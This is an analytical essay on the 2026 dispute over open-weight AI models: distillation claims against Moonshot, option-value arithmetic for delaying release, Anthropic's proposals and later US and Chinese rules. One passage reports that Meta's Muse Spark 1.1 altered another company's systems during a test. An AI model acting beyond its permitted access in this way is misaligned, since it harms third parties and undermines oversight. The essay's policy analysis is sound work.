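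But the student must already be a capable model. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens of text, and 30 billion tokens is only 0.3 per cent of ten trillion. Distillation can teach a model to reason through a problem, use tools or write in a certain way, but it can't replace the earlier broad training or the chips needed for it.

The signatories distinguish distillation as a "widely used technique" from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The distinction is sound. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and nobody objects. Other cases are wrongful because of the lack of permission and the means used to get around it, such as false accounts. The calculations are the same either way, which is why the signatories oppose sweeping restrictions on the technique. However, they don't say what makes an extraction unlawful. Breaking a service's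 terms is normally a breach of contract, and the officials who call it theft are assuming an answer to a question that the letter leaves open.

If Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot is true, Moonshot's conduct falls on the unlawful side of that line. TechRadar named Anthropic as the company whose work the White House said China had stolen. Anthropic's logs would be the best evidence, since they record what each account requested. A resemblance between K3's answers and Claude's would be much weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote and any new model may learn from it.

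The dates limit how much distillation could explain. If Moonshot distilled Fable 5, the June shutdown meant it had only about 18 days of public access to the model before announcing K3. A model of K3's size takes months to build, so Fable 5's answers could have contributed only to the last stages of training. If Moonshot distilled an older Claude model, it had plenty of time, but K3 outperformed that model overall, at least in Moonshot's own ranking, so something else must account for the improvement.

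K3's weakness at hacking is a further but ambiguous clue. A model trained on another model's answers can't learn much about hacking if the other model refuses to discuss it. One would therefore expect this weakness if K3 had learned a lot from a well-guarded Claude, but also if Moonshot had put its effort into other skills.

If the accusation is true, distillation most likely saved Moonshot time and money on the final stages of a model it could have built anyway. That would still be a real loss to Anthropic, but it would not mean that K3 is a copy of an American model, or that preventing distillation would stop Chinese developers from producing strong open-weight models.

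### The interests on each side

Nearly everyone in this dispute stands to make or lose money from it. Models and chips are what economists call complements, products that people use together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of AI through open-weight models would raise chip sales for companies like Nvidia. A free model also helps Nvidia by spreading demand over many hosts instead of a few giant customers that can design their own chips.

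The same logic applies to most of the other signatories. By August, Nvidia and its allies had gathered a list that included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, hosts such as CoreWeave and Together AI, and companies such as Uber and Zendesk that can build cheap models into their own products. Companies in this last group naturally want models to be cheap, because they use them as inputs. The AI Security Institute's test runs cost about seventy times less with DeepSeek's model than with Anthropic's, which shows how much a heavy user might save.

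Anthropic has the opposite interest. It sells access to closed models at premium prices, and K3's output tokens cost 70 per cent less than Fable 5's. 杨's article *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were each worth close to a trillion dollars and preparing to sell shares to the public. It is convenient for a company in that position to believe that powerful open-weight models are dangerous.

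None of this shows that anyone is wrong. Nvidia would probably have signed the letter whether or not open weights make AI safer and more innovative, so its signature barely supports that claim and doesn't count against it. Likewise, whether Anthropic's warnings about biology are right depends on how long it takes to make a vaccine, not on who gives the warning. When a speaker has an interest in a claim, readers have reason not to take it on trust and to look for figures the speaker may have wanted to leave out.

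Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights, although a ban would remove some of its cheapest competitors. The signatories admit that nobody can withdraw a model once it is released. OpenAI and Google signed even though they sell mostly closed models, but this counts for less because signing committed them to nothing.

Much of the economic evidence also comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the original signatories, has invested in OpenRouter. Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, another signatory. Yet the figure least favourable to the letter's economic case comes from Nagle's study with Yue, which found that without open models, customers in 2025 would have paid at most 3.5 per cent more.

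## The claim that restrictions would be premature

The signatories end by asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Calling a restriction premature implies that it could be right later, once some condition is met, but the letter doesn't name the condition. It might be that someone suffers harm, that researchers develop good tests, or that models reach a dangerous level of ability, and each of these leads to a different policy.

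### Premature before what?

The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which implies waiting for harm before imposing restrictions. Companies often work this way with products they can take back. A carmaker that learns of faulty brakes, for example, recalls the cars. But the signatories concede that developers can't recall open weights, so a government that waits for an open model to do harm can restrict only later models.

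Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting open models may be good enough when the first harm is small. If criminals use an open model to write better phishing emails, regulators can study the damage and apply what they learn to the next release. But waiting is a poor rule when the first harm could be as large as the pandemic Amodei fears.

The condition may already hold for hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins did real harm, but the attacker might have succeeded as well with another model. The signatories don't say whether a harm counts as "demonstrated" if it would have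 happened without the model's release.

"Premature" could instead mean that nobody can yet tell dangerous models from safe ones. Without a test, a government has to act on suspicion, as it did with the June order against Anthropic's models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off a ban or limit on "safety" grounds, and finds the worry reasonable after that order. But tests do exist for hacking, and British and American government testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights. Tests in biology are much less informative, so a rule that relied on them would be easier to call premature.

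The last reading is that restrictions should wait until models reach a dangerous level of capability. For hacking, this too may have happened. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American frontier developer tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) and found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Open models had apparently matched at least part of April's jump in hacking ability after the usual delay. The developer competes with Zhipu, but a US government institute also called the model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

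The committee chairmen think the greater danger is acting too late. They compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to replace, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

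The comparison is only partly fair. A carrier relies on its supplier for repairs and updates, while a company that has downloaded a model can run the same version for as long as it likes. The company can still lose access to the next version, or the right to use that version on the same terms. The argument also concerns dependence on China, so it is not a reason to restrict an American open-weight model.

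### What waiting is worth

A developer can't take back a model after publishing it, so there is value in waiting, which lets the developer decide later. Economists call this option value.

Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a loss of D. The expected value of releasing it at once is

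20 − 0.05D

If the developer waits one period for a perfect test, the first 10 units are gone. The developer then releases the model only if it is safe, which is worth

0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Waiting is better when

9.5 > 20 − 0.05D
0.05D > 10.5
D > 210

So the possible loss has to be more than 21 times the model's benefit in one period. The loss from an email assistant that occasionally helps a fraudster is probably smaller than that, but the loss from a model that could help cause a pandemic would be far larger.

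Real tests aren't perfect. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, the developer ends up releasing the model with probability 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975, and the dangerous half that got through still does its damage. Waiting is then worth

9.75 − 0.025D

and it is better than immediate release when

9.75 − 0.025D > 20 − 0.05D
0.025D > 10.25
D > 410

But the developer can also choose never to release the model, which is worth zero. Immediate release is worth less than zero once D exceeds 400. At a D of 410, immediate release and waiting for the test are both worth −0.5, so the developer should do neither. With a test this poor, waiting is never the best choice. The developer should release the model immediately if D is below 400 and never release it if D is above 400.

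Waiting for a test is the best choice for some values of D only if the test catches more than about 51 per cent of dangerous models. If it catches 90 per cent, waiting is best for any D between about 232 and 1,910. This partly supports the signatories if they meant that restrictions should wait for good tests, since compulsory testing with a bad test gives up a period of benefit and achieves very little. But where the possible loss is large, the lack of a good test is a reason not to publish at all.

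The same arithmetic shows why "real and demonstrated harms" is a better rule for closed models. Suppose the developer keeps the weights and sells access. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer notices during the first period and switches it off after a tenth of the loss. Immediate release is then worth

10 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1D = 19.5 − 0.005D

and waiting for a perfect test is better only when D exceeds 2,000, nearly ten times the figure for open weights. The closed model in this example is exactly as likely to be dangerous as the open one. The signatories object to "assuming that closed systems are safer by default", but the calculation needs only the assumption that a developer can switch a closed system off.

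### If a foreign developer does not wait

The signatories can reasonably reply that the calculation is based only on the American developer's decision, while a developer in Beijing may publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

Suppose that happens at the start of the first period, and that the foreign model is dangerous if the American one is. Attackers can then get what they need from the foreign model, whatever the American developer does. Most users can get the benefit from it too, so the American release would add perhaps 2 units a period, for customers who can't or won't use a Chinese model. Waiting loses 2 units and prevents no harm, however large D is.

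When the foreign release is likely but not certain, the two cases have to be weighed. If its probability is q, waiting for a perfect test is better when

(1 − q)(0.05D − 10.5) > 2q

If q is one half, D has to exceed 250, which is not much higher than before. If q is nine tenths, D has to exceed 570. The reply is decisive only when the foreign release is close to certain, because otherwise a large enough loss still justifies waiting.

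Anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the reply is strong for an American model no more dangerous than it, but weak for one that would match the best closed models at hacking or biology.

The reply is also about restrictions on releasing models, so it doesn't help against a ban on using Chinese ones, the measure officials were discussing in July. To oppose such a ban, the signatories have to argue from the benefits American companies would lose.

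### Whom each measure binds

"Restrictions" covers several measures that affect different people. Seven of them came up in the dispute.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Risk it reduces | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by US businesses | Law-abiding American companies | Hidden flaws in Chinese models, dependence on China | Criminals and foreign states |
| Ban on release | Developers under US law | Misuse of American open models | Models published abroad |
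| Testing before release | Developers under US law, and foreign ones who want the US market | Misuse and loss of control | Dangers the tests miss |
| Limits on government purchasing | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Hidden flaws in government systems | Most private use, and misuse |
| Sanctions on a developer | Companies that supply the developer | The developer's future progress | Weights already published |
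| Chip controls | Chip sellers and data centres | Progress of Chinese AI in general | Models already trained |
| Action against distillation | Developers who copy closed models | How quickly they catch up | Models built by other means |

A ban on business use would do the least to prevent misuse, because it restricts the users least likely to attack anyone. It makes more sense as protection against hidden backdoors. A ban on releasing open weights would stop American developers from adding to the danger, but Moonshot and DeepSeek could continue releasing theirs.

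Sanctions on AI developers are less restrictive than they sound. The Entity List restricts what other companies may supply to a listed developer, and officials hoped that listing would also cut off American use. But Zhipu was already on the list when it published the model that the House committee describes, and Hugging Face, an American company, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

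In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes one such chokepoint. People usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or use the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. If a model failed its safety assessment, the government could forbid these companies to distribute or host it. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which makes the public safer even though some criminals still get guns.

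The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing, unlike a gun. A small model that runs on a laptop would keep circulating. A ban on hosting would work better against a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run on their own hardware. Some attackers could still rent chips abroad, but a lone fraudster might give up. Governments can do more about larger models after the weights are released, so the signatories' concession about lost control is slightly too strong for the largest ones.

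Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the opposite side of the dispute, argues that Washington should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. It too says policymakers should focus on the firms that provide access to models.

### Anthropic's reply of 27 July

In his post, Amodei starts from the same distinction between measures. He argues that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without addressing either of the dangers that worry him most.

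Amodei thinks the greater danger is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has, which it could use to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Amodei writes that this danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights, and certainly not on whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

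The other danger is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models pursue aims nobody intended. Open weights matter here, wherever they come from. Amodei thinks they may be riskier than closed models because developers lose control of them. But an American ban on business use would do nothing about this, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

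Anthropic therefore supports three other measures:

1. **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways around the rules. China makes few advanced chips itself, and Amodei argues that it can't build more powerful models than America's without American ones. This mainly addresses the danger from authoritarian governments. It also slows the training of models that American law can't reach.
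2. **Distillation.** Governments should deter industrial-scale copying of closed models. Distillation saves computing power, so it partly defeats the chip controls. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.
3. **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

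Amodei accepts much of the letter. In the post, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that they widen access and give customers more control. He also agrees about competition, "at least for some use cases", and endorses the letter's request for targeted legal and commercial rules on distillation.

Amodei's post disputes the letter's security claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access favours defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, worries most about biology, and wants to settle the question by testing each model. The post leaves open whether open-weight models are riskier at all, which "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

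Amodei and the letter's signatories both reject a general ban on open weights. Nvidia and the other signatories write that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", and Amodei says much the same. The two sides also broadly agree about distillation. Their main difference is over compulsory testing, which the signatories never mention.

A signatory could support Amodei's third measure without contradicting the letter, or could call it the kind of premature restriction the letter warns against. The more than 270 companies that signed probably include some that hold each view.

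### Criticisms of the three measures

Critics suspect that large AI labs welcome compulsory testing because only they can afford it, a charge that the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes as "regulatory capture dressed as national security". If a full set of tests costs $2 million, it adds 0.2 per cent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, and 40 per cent to the cost of one that took $5 million. The firm considers Amodei's exemption for less capable models a genuine answer to the charge and "the right structure", but thinks that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone.

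The exemption leaves a gap, though. Suppose a start-up downloads a very capable model that has already passed the tests and fine-tunes it on legal documents. The new version is above the threshold, and fine-tuning can accidentally damage safeguards. Amodei doesn't say whether the start-up would have to repeat the tests. Requiring this would make the small companies that the exemption was supposed to protect pay for testing, but without it someone could publish a dangerous version of a tested model.

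Some critics think testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip closed models of their safeguards. That is true, but a closed developer can ban users who do this. A better reply is that testers should remove the safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the test measures what an attacker would get.

Jurisdiction is harder to deal with. Amodei admits that testing has to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part, and suggests that it might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. MacCarthy is also hopeful and thinks the United States should require any model sold there to meet its safety rules, which would give China a reason to agree. Until there is an agreement, a test requirement binds only American developers and foreign ones who want to sell in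 the United States. A foreign developer who just publishes the weights can ignore it, so q stays the same in the invented example.

The other two measures have drawn different complaints. Mishcon de Reya finds it hard to accept the objection to distillation from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It adds that Amodei's position on China amounts to saying capability is dangerous "in the wrong state's hands", which may be correct as American policy but is not an argument about safety. This criticism seems right about his argument on the danger from authoritarian governments, but it doesn't affect his argument for testing, which he applies to American models as well.

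The firm's broadest criticism is that keeping weights closed only delays the point at which attackers have good AI, and that everyone will eventually have to build systems that stay secure against them. Amodei could accept this and still want the delay, since a head start of a few months is valuable in cybersecurity, though in biology it would have to last years to be valuable.

Neither Anthropic nor Nvidia, which sells the chips, is impartial about chip controls. Mishcon de Reya, though otherwise sceptical, thinks controlling computing power is the only realistically enforceable option, because chips are scarce and traceable while anyone can copy software.

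### What Washington did

On the day the letter came out, Uren thought the Trump administration seemed "certain" to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. It did not do so in the following months. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models or listed their developers over distillation. It seems not to have listed them over distillation by early December either.

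The letter probably doesn't deserve credit for all of this. In June, five weeks before the letter, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had already approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, and that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.

The signatories may have had more influence on testing. Under an executive order of 2 June, officials drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework defined a covered model as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, which excluded open models. Axios also reported a provision that nothing in the framework should restrict open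 models once developers have released them. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to the Nvidia-led campaign.

The government can review closed models before release, even though their developers can withdraw them later, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw. This is close to the reverse of what the danger would suggest. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the exclusion also seems to cover the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot releases that most worry officials in Washington. A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to bind those companies, but it could have covered American open models.

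MacCarthy cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a test in which a contractor had left the model connected to the internet. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to excuse the newer model from the tests that the older one needed just because Meta had decided to publish it.

Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Outsiders can't easily tell what became of that idea because the government kept the framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. According to TechCentral.ie, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary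 scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

Congress concentrated on government purchasing. A bill that two House members introduced on 1 October would forbid federal agencies to buy or use AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The ban would also cover models derived from those companies' models by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's had cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

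Zhou expects such rules to discourage private use as well. An American start-up that fine-tunes Kimi K3 to read invoices could not sell the product to the Pentagon, and might choose a different model for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions. This way of discouraging use resembles the "slower and more durable" approach that one of Axios's sources described in July.

The House committees' report of 20 November groups its recommendations under five headings, including building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and imposing costs on "illicit extraction". None of the headings calls for a general ban.

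### The chip rule and China's draft

The administration's strongest measure was a Commerce Department rule on the remote use of American chips, issued on 16 November and effective three days later. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but they could rent time on them in foreign data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes this as a loophole that had long bothered members of Congress.

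According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, to get a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. A company needs far fewer than that to run Kimi K3, but far more to train a successor. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

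The same rule also removed the only American export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025, and a few months later the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce the rule that contained it. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the classification excluded open-weight models. By the end of November, the United States had tightened its controls on chips, as Amodei had asked, and loosened its formal controls on weights, as the signatories would presumably have wanted.

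Closed developers acted against distillation themselves. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that it had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, deployed a system to detect bulk extraction, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It reported that these measures had cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. They had also cost it revenue and sometimes disrupted legitimate customers.

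Beijing was working on its own controls. In the summer, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

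The exemption protects models that people can already download, which no government could recall anyway. It is less clear how freely Moonshot could publish its next model, since even the simplified process requires a license.

### Whether restrictions drive innovation overseas

The signatories warn that restrictions on open models can "drive innovation overseas". No direct evidence on this emerged between July and December, because the US government did not restrict American developers of open-weight models. The indirect evidence is mixed.

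Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models while their American competitors were free to publish whatever they liked, so American restrictions can't explain their lead. The House committees found that the United States had no open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands".

The prediction also conflates model development moving abroad with customers moving abroad. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models, because most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train their own or to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. The June order gives some support to this claim about customers, since Zhipu used the shutdown of Fable 5 to advertise GLM-5.2 as more dependable. An older Just Security article addresses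 development, arguing that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of publishing, and would probably stifle American developers without reducing foreign risks.

An article in Lawfare rejects the general form of the argument. It calls it a fallacy that any American self-restraint gives China the lead, and equally a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. The behaviour of closed developers is at least consistent with the first point, since their releases have faced a government review since August and none of the leading ones has moved abroad. But that review is voluntary and only a few months old, so it is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a strict law.

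Restrictions aimed at Chinese developers seem to have reduced innovation overseas, at least for now. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because developers of closed models had got better at blocking distillation. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports the same pressure from Washington and the American labs.

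These accounts come mostly from unnamed sources, and the chip rule was only a week old. Z.AI also adapted quickly. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. Chinese developers may learn to use chips more efficiently because they are scarce.

If the delays last, they will affect everyone who uses open models. Suppose the closed frontier advances steadily and a developer releases each new open model four months behind it. If the developer releases a model every twelve months instead of every six, the average lag of its best model grows from seven months to ten. Assuming no other developer fills the gap, software makers would get an average of three more months to fix flaws before attackers could download a model that finds them.

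Slower Chinese releases would also weaken the signatories' best reply, that a foreign developer will publish an equal model anyway. The chip rule, the action against distillation and China's own controls all make that less certain. In the invented example, q falls, and waiting for a test becomes the better choice at a smaller loss D. But American companies that rely on Chinese open models would have fewer good ones and would benefit more from each American release. If an American release brought 20 units a period instead of 10, with no foreign rival, the loss needed to justify waiting for a perfect test would rise from 210 to 420.
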